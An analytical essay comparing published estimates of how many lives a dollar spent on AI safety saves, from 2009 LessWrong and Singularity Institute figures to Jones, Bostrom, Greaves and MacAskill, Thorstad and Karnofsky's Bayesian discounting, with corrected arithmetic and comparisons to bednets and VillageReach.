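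A reader then asked Salamon for her current estimate, however rough, and suggested that even something like "$1 to $50 per life saved" would be interesting. The figure in the 2009 talk comes to 12.5 cents per life, so the reader's prices were 8 to 400 times higher. Even at $50 per life, AI safety would have been more than ten times cheaper than VillageReach. "Lower though still high" could mean anything in that range, and Salamon doesn't seem to have given a number.

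## What did other versions of the calculation give?

Other people made the same kind of estimate with different inputs. Their results range from 21 lives saved per dollar to less than one life per million dollars, counting only people now alive. Each assumed that 7 billion, 8 billion, or at least 5 billion lives were at stake, so nearly all of the spread comes from how much they thought a given sum would lower the risk.

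### A hundred papers for $10 million

At the Institute's Rationality Minicamp in 2011, some participants spent an evening estimating the value of persuading AI researchers to take safety seriously. One of them published the result on LessWrong as *Safety Culture and the Marginal Effect of a Dollar*. In their model, a randomly chosen AI researcher has the insight that makes AI possible, and humanity survives only if that researcher takes safety seriously. The participants put the risk from AI at 10% and guessed that 100 good papers in the right journals would persuade 30% of researchers. Each paper would cost $100,000, roughly a year of a graduate student's time with overheads.

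The whole programme therefore costs $10 million and lowers the risk by three percentage points. The reduction per dollar is

0.1 × 0.3 ÷ (100 × $100,000) = 3 × 10⁻⁹

and multiplying by 7 billion people gives 21 lives per dollar. The post has the 3 × 10⁻⁹ right but then gives "a little over two" lives, which is ten times too low.

The author then argued from the wrong number, two lives per dollar. They wrote that the plan was an extraordinarily good deal unless a further penalty of at least 1,000 applied somewhere, and they couldn't find one. A penalty of 1,000 on two lives per dollar gives around $500 per life, close to GiveWell's $545 for VillageReach. With the correct figure of 21 lives per dollar, the penalty would have to be about 11,000.

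Commenters proposed several reasons to lower the estimate. Yudkowsky, who had not been at the meeting, objected that worrying about safety doesn't teach a researcher how to build a safe AI. At best, he argued, such a researcher would drop out, and the next one in line would destroy the world a little later. If he was right, winning over 30% of researchers would delay the disaster, but it would save people only if somebody used the delay to solve the harder problem of building a safe AI. Another commenter replied that the persuaded academics might work on that problem themselves, and that universities had far more clever people than the Institute ever would.

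The post also defines the 10% as the chance that somebody creates AI, but then uses it as the risk from AI. One reader pointed out that the model requires a narrower probability, the chance that AI would kill everyone if no precautions were taken but no one if they were.

The author accepted that the model overestimated the benefit, but not by orders of magnitude. Another commenter clarified that a couple of participants had drafted the model and that the Institute did not advocate it. A different commenter, who had attended the minicamp, thought the model's assumptions were systematically too favourable. For instance, careless projects can move faster than careful ones, so the first researcher to succeed is not a random pick.

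### Two lower estimates from 2010

A year earlier, a LessWrong commenter had made a much more cautious estimate for a sceptic who wanted to see the calculation that should lead people to give most of their money to the Institute. The commenter assumed that AI had a 1% chance of causing extinction within a century, and that spending $10 million a year would cut that chance by a tenth, simply because the danger would be in the public eye and developers would take more care. The commenter concluded that $1 billion would save about a million lives, at $1,000 per life, which was about as good as the best conventional charities.

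This is also an arithmetic slip. A tenth of 1% is 0.001, and 0.001 of 7 billion people is 7 million, so the cost is $143 per life. VillageReach would be the better choice if AI safety cost $1,000 per life, but at $143, AI safety is nearly four times better. If the same spending cut the risk by a fortieth instead of a tenth, however, VillageReach would be slightly ahead.

The sceptic saw no reason to believe the 1% figure. The commenter answered that nobody could yet have observed anything that would settle it, so people had to use whatever number they believed. That is a reasonable way to make up one's own mind, but it gives a sceptic no reason to donate.

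Beckstead gave an even lower estimate in August 2010, while arguing with Karnofsky in the comments on GiveWell's blog. He believed that a lifetime of effective donations could reduce existential risk by one in a billion, the same reduction that Salamon's figure implied for a single dollar. That is equivalent to saving about seven of the people now alive, in expectation.

Beckstead didn't say how much a lifetime of donations came to. If it came to $500,000, saving a life would cost about $71,000. Amodei hoped to save about 20 children with $10,000.

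Beckstead used one in a billion as a minimum he could defend, not as his best estimate. A minimum was enough for his argument that a small chance can still be worth acting on, as it can be when voting in a swing state. But at that minimum, a donor who counts only present lives should give to VillageReach, so the argument for donating to reduce existential risk would have to rest on future generations.

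### How much should a country spend?

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones assumed that AI would be developed and estimated the share of national income worth spending to make it safer. American regulators value a life at about $10 million when they assess safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year of American GDP per person (about $85,000). Jones also noted that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, when it faced a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

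In the model, people divide their income y between consumption c and safety spending x so as to maximise

u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × βV

Here u(c) is the satisfaction they get from consuming now, V is the value of the rest of their lives, β discounts V because it lies in the future, and δ(x) is the chance of extinction after spending x. At the best x, another dollar spent on safety does as much good as another dollar of consumption. Jones's baseline assumes a 1% risk of extinction ten years from now, at most half of which money can remove. Spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable part, lowering the risk from 1% to 0.75%.

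With these inputs, Jones found that the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years. Halving the initial risk lowers this to 8.3%, and giving weight to one future population the size of today's raises it to 29.5%. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with inputs drawn at random from wide ranges. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. In a third of the runs it was best to spend nothing, because the risk was very low or the money did too little.

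The baseline answer fails a simple check, however. Spending a year's GDP costs $85,000 per person and lowers each person's risk of death by a quarter of a percentage point, or $34 million per life saved. That is more than three times the value Jones places on a life. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 per person and lowers the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at Jones's value of a life.

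The problem seems to be that the model measures income in decades but the value of life in years of consumption, which makes safety spending look ten times too good. With consistent units, the baseline inputs justify no spending, and the risk has to be above roughly 2.4% before any spending is worthwhile. Jones cites a survey in which the median AI researcher put the risk at 5% or 10%, depending on the question. At 5%, with the other inputs unchanged, optimal spending in the corrected model is about 8% of GDP a year. Jones may well be right that rich countries should spend far more, but only if the risk is higher, or the spending more effective, than the baseline assumes.

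Jones had no data on how effective the spending would be, and in the simulations, spending a year's GDP removed anywhere from 0 to 99% of the removable risk. Lashkari, in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, questioned what the investment would consist of, since most proposals for making AI safer also affect how people develop it. As in the earlier calculations, it was easier to estimate the value of survival than how much a dollar would improve the chances of it.

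A government deciding what to pay for its own citizens' safety also has a different problem from a donor who wants to save as many people as possible. A commenter on the EA Forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* made this point about Jones's paper, noting that charities GiveWell recommends save a life for about $5,000, one two-thousandth of the $10 million.

Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* used simpler arithmetic than Jones to reach a similar conclusion. They proposed that the United States spend up to $400 billion over a decade on preventing nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters, and judged that this would lower the chance of a catastrophe killing at least 5 billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points. That saves 181,500 Americans on average, at $2.2 million each, well within what regulators will pay. Counting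 everyone, it saves 5 million people at $80,000 each. They thought 0.5 points was a better estimate, which would lower the figure to $16,000. AI accounts for at most $10 billion of the money, so we can infer little from the result about AI safety alone.

### The price of a percentage point

*Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, which appeared on the EA Forum in 2026 but dates from some years earlier, includes an estimate for AI safety research. Its author guessed that the AI safety community had lowered existential risk by between 0.01% and 2%, and assumed that it had 300 to 10,000 people, each costing $70,000 to $150,000 a year, with careers of three to seven years so far. The resulting cost was $1.8 million to $1.25 billion for each hundredth of a percentage point of risk reduction, or about $2 to $1,600 per life with 8 billion people alive. SoGive, the group that commissioned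 the work, suspected that the community was smaller and had achieved more than the author assumed, which would lower these costs.

The table converts all of these estimates to the same units.

| Estimate | Date | Inputs | Lives per dollar | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salamon's Summit talk | 2009 | 7% lower risk for an implied $61 million | 8 | 12.5 cents |
| LessWrong comment | 2010 | 1% risk cut by a tenth for $1 billion | 0.007 | $143 |
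| Beckstead, on GiveWell's blog | 2010 | One in a billion for a lifetime of donations, here taken as $500,000 | 0.000014 | $71,000 |
| *Safety Culture and the Marginal Effect of a Dollar* | 2011 | 10% risk, 30% of researchers persuaded, $10 million | 21 | 5 cents |
| Shulman and Thornley | 2025 | 0.1 points lower risk (nuclear, pandemic and AI) for $400 billion | 0.0000125 | $80,000 |
| Jones, baseline | 2025 | 0.25 points lower risk for a year of US GDP | 0.0000007 | $1.45 million |
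| *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* | 2026 | 0.01 points lower risk for $1.8 million to $1.25 billion | 0.0006 to 0.44 | $2 to $1,600 |

The Jones row has a lower cost than the $34 million above because it assumes that American spending protects all 8 billion people.

Reducing the risk by one percentage point costs about $3 million in the minicamp model, $9 million in Salamon's, $10 billion in the 2010 comment and $116 trillion in Jones's baseline. The highest cost is about 35 million times the lowest. The assumed risk from AI varies much less, from 1% to 64%. The 64% figure is the chance, in Salamon's talk, that AI arrives and would be deadly without safeguards.

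Diminishing returns don't explain Jones's figure, though they could account for some of the difference, since the first $10 million should do more per dollar than the last trillion. On Jones's curve, the first dollar does only about 1.4 times as much as the average dollar in the first year's worth of GDP. Jones and the minicamp participants made very different guesses about what money can do.

### How the errors multiply

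The minicamp model is good for testing how much the inputs matter, because its author looked for a penalty of 1,000 and found none. In the next table, each input is less favourable by a factor of 3 or 10. The 1% risk comes from the 2010 comment. The 10% chance that taking safety seriously is enough is the low end of another minicamp participant's suggested range. The other changes are invented but modest.

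| Input | In the model | Changed to | Lives per dollar so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk from AI | 10% | 1% | 2.1 |
| Researchers whom the papers persuade | 30% | 10% | 0.7 |
| Papers needed | 100 | 300 | 0.23 |
| Cost of a paper | $100,000 | $300,000 | 0.078 |
| Chance that a persuaded researcher's AI is safe | 100% | 10% | 0.0078 |
| Chance that nobody else would have persuaded them | 100% | 33% | 0.0026 |

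None of these changes alone brings AI safety's cost per life close to VillageReach's, but together they raise it by a factor of 8,100, to about $390. AI safety is then only slightly cheaper than VillageReach, and if the estimate were too low by another factor of two, AI safety would cost more per life.

Such errors would partly cancel if they were independent and equally likely to go either way. Errors of these sizes would typically combine to a factor of about 50. (The logarithm of the combined error is the square root of the sum of the squared logarithms of the individual errors.) *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* shows the same effect. Combining the most extreme values of all its inputs would give costs that differ by a factor of 33,000, but its reported range spans a factor of 700.

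The original minicamp model sets two of its inputs at a probability of 100%, which can only be too high. The person who chose the inputs may also have been optimistic about all of them.

A single input can also be badly wrong by accident. Hazem (2026), in *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?*, attributed a 0.75% chance of AI catastrophe to the forecasting group Samotsvety. A month later, one of its members pointed out that the group's estimate had been 25%, 33 times as high. Hazem thought the error probably came from using Claude to find sources, and warned that other numbers in the post were likely to be wrong too.

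## What changes when future generations are counted?

Salamon's estimate of eight lives per dollar counted only one generation of about 7 billion people. If humanity could have 10¹⁶ descendants (ten million billion), which Bostrom considered a cautious figure, the same 7% and implied $61 million give about 11 million lives per dollar. Beckstead's lifetime of donations lowered existential risk by one in a billion, which saved seven people now alive. With that many descendants, it would save ten million.

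These results are larger only because the calculation includes more lives, not because of any new knowledge about AI or about what a donation achieves. Whether to use the larger number depends partly on ethics and partly on how likely those descendants are to exist even if AI goes well.

### Where the population figures come from

Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) is mainly about what is lost by delaying space settlement. He supposed that people could eventually settle the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, and that it contains about 10¹³ stars. If each star supports 10 billion people, then 10²³ people can live at once, and each century of delay prevents about that many lives. Bostrom also considered minds that run on computers. A computer powered by a star might manage 10⁴² operations per second, and simulating a human brain might take 10¹⁷. One star would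 then support 10²⁵ minds, and the supercluster 10³⁸.

Bostrom concluded from these numbers that safety matters far more than developing technology quickly. The stars will last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades loses a tiny fraction of the future's possible value, while extinction loses all of it. If the future lasts a billion years, reducing extinction risk by one percentage point is worth as much as avoiding a delay of 10 million years. As the EA Forum's entry *Astronomical waste* explains, most people who use the phrase now mean the loss if humanity never expands into space, not the loss from expanding late.

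In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom began with a version that needs no space travel. He assumed that Earth stays habitable for another billion years, which is 10⁷ centuries, and that a billion people live on it at any time. If each lives for a century, the total is 10⁷ × 10⁹ = 10¹⁶ lives. Now suppose that some effort lowers existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point, or 10⁻⁸. Multiplying gives

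10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸

or 100 million expected lives.

Bostrom then allowed for digital minds spread across the reachable universe, which he estimated would have at least 10⁵⁴ years of experience, equal to 10⁵² lives of a hundred years. He assumed only a 1% chance that this figure was right and a reduction in risk of a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point (10⁻²⁰). He valued that reduction at a hundred billion times a billion lives, or 10²⁰. But multiplying his inputs gives 10³⁰ lives, so his figure is ten billion times too low, though the error doesn't change the conclusion.

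Neither calculation includes a price for the reduction in risk.

The philosophers Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, argued that the most important feature of what we do today is its effect on the far future. They used these estimates by the researcher Toby Newberry:

| Future of civilisation | Centuries | Lives per century | Total lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| On Earth, lasting as long as a typical mammal species | 10⁴ | 10¹⁰ | 10¹⁴ |
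| On Earth, with digital minds | 10⁴ | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁸ |
| Across the Solar System | 10⁸ | 10¹⁹ | 10²⁷ |
| Across the Solar System, with digital minds | 10⁷ | 10²³ | 10³⁰ |
| Across the Milky Way | 10¹¹ | 10²⁵ | 10³⁶ |
| Across the Milky Way, with digital minds | 10¹¹ | 10³⁴ | 10⁴⁵ |

An average over futures like these depends almost entirely on the largest ones. Suppose someone expects 10 billion people per century for a million years. A 50% chance that there will be no future people only halves that expectation, but a 1% chance of a trillion people per century for 100 million years makes the original expectation 100 times larger. A 0.01% chance that biological humans fill the Milky Way adds 10³² lives. Greaves and MacAskill think it would be overconfident to be nearly certain that this won't happen, since there is no known scientific obstacle to settling space.

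Even people who find all this too speculative can arrive at a large number of expected future lives. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the paper assumes a 0.1% chance that 10 billion people will live in each century for a billion years, which gives 10¹⁴ expected lives. Greaves and MacAskill consider 10²⁴ the lowest reasonable estimate once they allow for space settlement and digital minds.

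### Does a dollar save 10¹⁸ lives?

Numbers of this kind entered the argument about the Singularity Institute in August 2010. Sinick had written a LessWrong post, *Transparency and Accountability*, saying that the Institute was not yet open enough about its work to deserve donations. He at first recommended GiveWell's top charities instead, even to donors who took astronomical waste seriously. (In 2014 he added that the Institute had changed a lot and the criticisms no longer applied.)

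One commenter replied with a calculation meant to be absurdly favourable to Sinick. The commenter assumed that poor accountability made the Institute a million times less effective than it could be, that even the best charity could lower the chance of unsafe AI by only one in a billion, and that an AI disaster would set humanity back by only 100 years. The commenter apparently also put the chance of advanced AI at one in a billion. Under these assumptions, giving $1 a year would still save an expected 10¹⁸ lives.

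The three small factors multiply to 10⁻²⁴. Multiplying this by Bostrom's 10³⁸ lives per century of delay gives 10¹⁴ lives, so the commenter presumably started from a larger population.

A reader complained that anyone who makes up the numbers can get whatever result they like. The commenter answered that this isn't so if the numbers are far less favourable than the ones you believe. That is a reasonable answer about quantities, but a critic in the thread pointed out that the commenter had also made structural choices, all in the Institute's favour. The commenter gave people in the distant future full weight, treated creating a life as saving one, and left out the people who might die now if resources were diverted to settling space.

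Readers even disagreed about how many people a technologically advanced future would contain. One thought digital people could copy themselves like software and live at very high densities, while another thought there might equally well be about one person per planet.

### Discounting the future

Economists usually give a benefit less weight the later it arrives. At a discount rate of 5% a year, the value of a benefit 300 years away is divided by 1.05³⁰⁰, or about 2.3 million. A commenter who worked this out said that discounting was "nowhere near enough" to defeat the argument. It reduces the estimate of 10¹⁸ lives per dollar to about 4 × 10¹¹.

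But if the wait is 1,000 years, the same rate divides the benefit by more than 10²¹, so the dollar saves less than a thousandth of a life. Any constant discount rate eventually outweighs the population figures, because discounting is exponential and settlers who can't travel faster than light can't keep multiplying exponentially forever.

But a reader complained that discounting at 5% a year makes the next generation count for only a quarter as much as this one. At that rate, saving one person today is better than saving 39 billion people 500 years from now. The critic suggested that one reason to accept this is a lack of reciprocity, since people in the future don't care about our wishes. The same reasoning would count against funding vaccines for infants in Mozambique, who don't care about an American donor's wishes either, but nobody in the thread drew that conclusion.

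Yudkowsky had argued in 2008 against valuing people less simply because they live later, and some of the commenters relied on his argument. We should lower the estimate if the future people may never exist, but we can do this by including the probability that they will exist, without also discounting them for living later. Even the philosopher David Thorstad, one of the main critics of longtermism, said on Pierson and Gibert's bioethics podcast (*#18 David Thorstad*) that philosophers generally don't discount future benefits.

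### Is creating a life the same as saving one?

The critic also objected to the word "saved". If a life that never begins counts as a life lost, the critic wrote, then we ought to pay women to have babies, kill the infants and get pregnant again, and count each birth as a life saved. The example doesn't work, because killing the infant destroys nearly all of the good that the birth did. But the objection behind it is serious, because the 10¹⁸ people are not in danger in the way that a child with malaria is. If humanity dies out, they will never exist, so they can't miss the lives they would have had.

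Total utilitarians hold that the best outcome has the largest sum of welfare, so an additional happy life is a gain whoever lives it. On the person-affecting view, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone, and failing to create a happy person harms no one. A donor who holds this view should count only people alive now (and perhaps those who will exist whatever we do), which brings the number of lives in the calculation back to a few billion.

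A compromise between the two views doesn't help the critic much. Even if a possible person gets one ten-thousandth of the weight of an actual one, Bostrom's 10¹⁶ lives count as much as a trillion actual lives, over a hundred times the number of people alive.

Bostrom argued in 2003 that a person-affecting donor should care about existential risk too, because people alive today might live for an extremely long time if the necessary technology arrives soon enough. That is true but incomplete, because it also gives this donor a reason to speed up the technology, which the total utilitarian mostly lacks.

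### Comparing probabilities instead of lives

In 2013, Yudkowsky objected to Salamon's count of 7 billion lives, arguing that the value of future galaxies far exceeds that of everyone now alive. He wanted to measure how much each dollar raises the probability of an "OK outcome" instead of how many lives it saves. Bostrom had already proposed nearly the same thing as a rule of thumb for altruists.

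Measuring efforts by how much they raise the chance of a good future lets a donor compare two AI safety groups without knowing whether humanity will have 10¹⁶ descendants or 10⁵². If one group raises that chance by *a* and another raises it by *b*, and the future holds N lives, the N cancels and the first group's work is worth *a*N/*b*N = *a*/*b* times as much as the second's.

A commenter on Sinick's post had made a related point in 2010. If a donor counts future generations and the Institute makes extinction more likely, even burning the money would be better than giving it to the Institute. If the Institute makes extinction noticeably less likely, VillageReach can't compete, because its effect on extinction is at most slight and indirect. Either way, the donor should compare the Institute with other ways of reducing the same risk, such as giving to the Future of Humanity Institute or saving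 the money until a better group appears. Sinick agreed that this was fair. He removed VillageReach from his post and recommended saving the money in a fund for a future charity.

N cancels only if both efforts protect the same future, though. If one group works to prevent extinction and another works to make a surviving civilisation kinder, the donor has to ask how good each future would be. A donor comparing AI safety with vaccines also has to keep N in the calculation.

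### What does $100 of AI safety achieve?

Greaves and MacAskill compared AI safety with insecticide-treated bednets, which they took as roughly the best way to help people in the near future. By GiveWell's figures, bednets save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100.

For AI, they supposed that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would prevent at least 1% of the catastrophes that would otherwise occur, and counted this as a fall of 0.001 percentage points in existential risk. That implies a risk from AI of only 0.1%, much lower than the 5% or 10% that AI researchers gave in the survey Jones cites. A gift of $100 is one ten-millionth of $1 billion, so it lowers the risk by 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁷ = 10⁻¹². The lives saved then depend on the expected future population:

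| Expected future lives | Lives saved per $100 | Compared with bednets |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ (their main estimate) | 1 trillion | 40 trillion times as many |
| 10¹⁸ | 1 million | 40 million times as many |
| 10¹⁴ | 100 | 4,000 times as many |

Greaves and MacAskill state their ethical assumptions openly. They value a choice by its expected value and an outcome by its total welfare, and they count digital minds as people if their moral status is at least comparable to ours. They argue that their conclusion still holds under several changes to these assumptions. For instance, AI might leave a civilisation in a bad state for a very long time. Preventing that would help whoever lived in it, so it can matter even to people who don't consider extinction itself a loss.

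The assumption about money has much less support. It is a judgement about what $1 billion might do, and an earlier version of the paper, quoted in a critical blog post called *Against longtermism*, had already used it. In that version, a quadrillion (10¹⁵) lives are to come, and a $10,000 donation to AI safety saves 100,000 of them, or 1,000 lives per $100. The main estimate in 2021 is a billion times higher, entirely because it assumes a larger future population.

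If we count only the 8 billion people alive today, $1 billion spent on AI safety saves 80,000 lives at $12,500 each, and bednets are about three times more cost-effective. AI safety comes out ahead only when we count future people, but it doesn't take very many of them. AI safety matches bednets if humanity can expect 25 billion lives, which is two and a half centuries at 10 billion people per century. On these assumptions, a donor could reject the idea of digital minds and galactic civilisations and still prefer AI safety, as long as humanity would otherwise last a few hundred years.

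### Thorstad's three mistakes

In *Three Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk* (2023), Thorstad, who began working on longtermism at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, criticised calculations like Bostrom's for their estimates of how many future people anyone can expect to save. He did not dispute that future people matter.

One mistake is to confuse the risk over all of history with the risk over a period that people today can affect. Bostrom's reduction of a millionth of a percentage point applies to the total risk over a billion years. To bring it about, someone has to give humanity at least a 10⁻⁸ chance of surviving 10⁷ centuries in a row. If the risk in each century is r, this requires

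(1 − r)^10,000,000 ≥ 10⁻⁸

and r can't be higher than about 1.8 in a million. The philosopher Toby Ord, who is worried about existential risk, estimates this century's risk at 1 in 6, or about 90,000 times that. A reduction that sounds almost too small to notice turns out to require that humanity be extraordinarily safe, century after century, for a billion years.

Calculations also go wrong when they ignore background risk. Preventing an AI catastrophe this century doesn't protect anyone from a nuclear war, an engineered pandemic, or a different AI in the next century, so the donor saves only the people who will live before something else kills everyone.

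Suppose that the risk of extinction is 20% in every century and that 10 billion people live in each century humanity survives. The expected number of lives is

10 billion × (0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + …) = 10 billion × 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 40 billion

even though the Earth could support ten billion people per century for millions of centuries. Lowering this century's risk from 20% to 19% raises the total to 40.5 billion, a gain of 500 million. Removing this century's risk completely raises it to 50 billion. The gain is then 10 billion lives, which is exactly one century's worth of people.

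This cap doesn't depend on the 20%. If the risk is the same in every century, removing a fraction *f* of this century's risk gains *f* times one century's population. A lower constant risk gives humanity a longer expected future but leaves less risk to remove. If the danger never ends, believing that the world is extremely dangerous doesn't make the work more valuable. The constant risk acts just like a discount rate, even if future people matter as much as present people.

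On these assumptions, Greaves and MacAskill's $1 billion saves an expected 500,000 lives (10⁻⁵ × 50 billion), or one life per $2,000. AI safety is still better than bednets, but by a factor of 2 instead of 40 trillion. Bednets would be better if the $1 billion lowered the risk by only a third as much as they supposed, and nobody has measured the effect anywhere near that precisely.

Thorstad's remaining complaint is that people who make these estimates often assume humanity will grow until it fills the space available. Populations in rich countries have stopped doing this. Suppose women everywhere have 1.5 children on average, when about 2.1 are needed to keep the population steady. Each generation is then about 71% as large as the one before, and all future generations together total only two and a half times the present one. With 8 billion people now, that is 20 billion more before humanity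 dies out. Adding the people alive today gives 28 billion, close to the 25 billion at which AI safety and bednets have equal expected value.

Nobody can know that birth rates will stay at 1.5 children per woman forever, and over thousands of years even a small group that has larger families could reverse the decline. Greaves and MacAskill expect technology to make much larger populations possible, as it has in the past. But even if technology could support a trillion people, people may not choose to have that many children. Digital minds might avoid this limit because people could copy them, which is one reason the largest estimates depend on them so heavily.

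Thorstad told Pierson and Gibert that once you challenge the usual claims, the value of preventing existential risk may fall below that of preventing malaria. He did not mean that work on existential risk is worthless, and he praised effective altruists for warning about pandemics before Covid-19.

### What if the danger is temporary?

Longtermists usually reply that the risk won't stay constant. They argue that humanity is in a "time of perils", in which it has become powerful enough to destroy itself but has not yet learned to prevent this. If humanity survives this period, they expect the risk to fall and stay low, a condition Ord calls existential security.

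Suppose that the risk is 20% this century and one in a million in every later century, still with 10 billion people per century. If humanity survives this century, it can expect about 10¹⁶ lives. Lowering this century's risk by Greaves and MacAskill's 10⁻⁵ then saves an expected 10¹¹ lives for $1 billion, or 100 lives per dollar.

The astronomical results depend on the risk falling by a factor of 200,000 and staying that low for something like a million centuries. If it falls only to 1% per century, the same spending saves a life for $100, which is much better than bednets but 10,000 times worse than one cent per life. How soon the risk falls matters less. If the dangerous period lasts ten centuries instead of one, humanity has to survive nine more centuries with a 20% risk in each, which leaves about 13% of the benefit.

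The risk might fall so far because people settle other planets. That would help against an asteroid or a pandemic confined to Earth, but perhaps not against a hostile AI, which could travel too. Better institutions might make war less likely, but it is hard to see why they would last a hundred million years when no human institution has lasted more than a tiny fraction of that. The most ambitious suggestion is that safe and very capable AI would control the other dangers. If that's right, AI safety deserves more credit than other work on existential risk, because preventing an AI catastrophe would also end the dangerous period. But donors would have to accept quite specific assumptions about what such an AI would do, and for how long.

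Thorstad thinks the time of perils is among the most speculative ideas in effective altruism and lacks the kind of evidence that first impressed him about the movement. A longtermist can answer that the idea doesn't have to be likely. A 1% chance that the risk will fall to one in a million would be enough to make AI safety worth one life per dollar, 4,000 times as good as bednets.

This is probably the best argument for counting the distant future, and it is why assuming constant risk doesn't settle the matter. Thorstad has to show that the chance of a safe distant future is far below 1%, and pointing out that nobody has shown the risk will fall isn't enough. But the same arithmetic doesn't support the longtermist if the chance is small enough. At one in a billion, the possibility of a safe distant future adds lives at a cost of $10 million each, so the choice between AI safety and bednets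 depends on the people of the next few centuries.

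## Should a rough estimate be marked down before anyone acts on it?

Karnofsky thought rough estimates should be marked down. In GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (August 2011), he argued that donors who take a rough estimate at face value will usually overrate the charity, even if the estimate is as likely to be too low as too high. His argument was about charity in general, but he also directed it at the claim that charities working to prevent human extinction must be the best to support because "any imaginable probability of success" would be enough.

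### The explicit expected-value method

Karnofsky opposed ranking charities by rough estimates of what a dollar achieves. Someone doing this multiplies several guesses together and admits that the result is unreliable, but uses it anyway on the grounds that the errors could go either way. If anyone objects, they apply a discount that sounds severe, such as a 75% chance that the charity fails. This only divides the estimate by four, which leaves an enormous estimate still enormous.

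One of his examples came from Will Crouch of Giving What We Can, now known as William MacAskill. In 2010 Crouch recommended Deworm the World, a charity that helped treat parasitic worms in Kenya and India. A standard reference work gave the cost of deworming as $3.40 per disability-adjusted life-year (DALY), a year of healthy life lost to illness or early death. The charity spent about 74% of its money on deworming. Crouch assumed that it wasted the rest, so he divided $3.40 by 0.74 and got $4.60, still slightly better than the most optimistic figure for tuberculosis treatment. He adjusted for waste but not for the chance that the $3.40 estimate was wrong.

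Karnofsky thought the method led to strange choices. Suppose you can save a drowning child by ruining a $1,000 suit, but you make a wild guess that $1,000 of medical research would save two lives. Going by the estimates alone, you should let the child drown and donate the money. The method also gives charities a reason to announce impressive programmes and reveal nothing about their progress, since donors who use it don't penalise secrecy.

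His simplest example was a choice of restaurant. A new one has three reviews averaging 5 stars, and an older one has 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the older one's rating more. BeerAdvocate, a website that ranks beers, handles the same problem with a formula:

adjusted rating = (v × R + m × C) ÷ (v + m)

The site rates a beer by averaging its v reviews, which have a mean of R, with m imaginary reviews at C, the average for all beers. At the time, m was 10 and C was 3.66. With those numbers, the new restaurant would get 3.97 and the old one 4.70, and the new one would need 35 five-star reviews to overtake the old one.

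The imaginary reviews act as a prior, meaning what someone believes before seeing the evidence. BeerAdvocate gave no reason for using ten. Karnofsky believed that the site had once used more, and that lesser-known beers overtook the famous ones when it changed the number. For charities, it isn't clear which average to use either. A donor could compare a deworming charity with other deworming charities, with all health charities, or with everything people do to help others. The donor doesn't know the average for any of these groups.

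### The mathematics of a Bayesian adjustment

Amodei, whose donation to VillageReach GiveWell had published, wrote up the mathematics for Karnofsky. Suppose that the value of charities follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. An estimate x has a normal error with standard deviation s. Bayes's theorem, the rule for combining a prior with new evidence, then gives

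adjusted value = (μ/σ² + x/s²) ÷ (1/σ² + 1/s²)

This is an average of the prior and the estimate, each weighted by the inverse of its variance (the standard deviation squared). Karnofsky set μ to 0 and σ to 1. Zero stands for the value of an average charity, and 1 for a charity one standard deviation better than that. The formula becomes x/(1 + s²), so an estimate of 10 shrinks as follows:

| Standard deviation of the error | Adjusted value |
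|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 |
| 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 1 |
| 10 | about 0.1 |

In the last row the error is as large as the estimate, so the true value could easily be zero. If every rough estimate X has an error of X, the adjusted value is X/(X² + 1). An estimate of 1 is then adjusted to 0.5, an estimate of 10 to about 0.1, and an estimate of 100 to about 0.01. Above 1, the more a charity claims to achieve, the less a donor should expect from it. Karnofsky offered this as an answer to Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger with no evidence gets what he demands by naming enough victims.

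A donor can take larger claims seriously if separate lines of evidence support them. Karnofsky calculated the effect that November in GiveWell's *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry*. If K independent estimates all give X, and each has an error of X, the adjusted value is X/(1 + X²/K). When X is 10, the adjusted value is about 0.1 with one estimate, 0.4 with four, and 5 with a hundred. Estimates that share data and assumptions raise the adjusted value much less than the same number of independent estimates would.

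The philosopher Toby Ord, a founder of Giving What We Can, doubted that the error should grow as fast as the estimate, and suggested X/2 or the square root of X instead. An error of X/2 has the same effect as having four estimates, so the adjusted value still peaks and then falls as X grows. With the square root, the adjusted value becomes X/(1 + X), which keeps rising but never exceeds 1. Karnofsky answered that for back-of-the-envelope estimates, the chance that the true value is zero should stay about the same however high the estimate goes. That seems right for Salamon's calculation, since the chance that current work makes the difference could be close to zero whatever number of lives she multiplied it by.

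Several readers pointed out that Karnofsky was objecting only to a bad way of calculating expected value, not to maximising it. Amodei thought this understated the disagreement. Amodei wrote that expected value could be the right goal and still be the wrong thing to calculate, just as nobody should explain the Second World War by simulating every particle on Earth. People with good judgement often do better with rough ideas about what matters.

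Sinick, the GiveWell volunteer, replied that charities probably differ by many orders of magnitude, and that intuition is often insensitive to differences that large. He expected calculation to be useful for comparing extinction risks with aid. Amodei disagreed. He thought most of the threats were poorly understood and far off, and that the hard question was whether anyone could do anything about them yet.

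### How surprising is eight lives per dollar?

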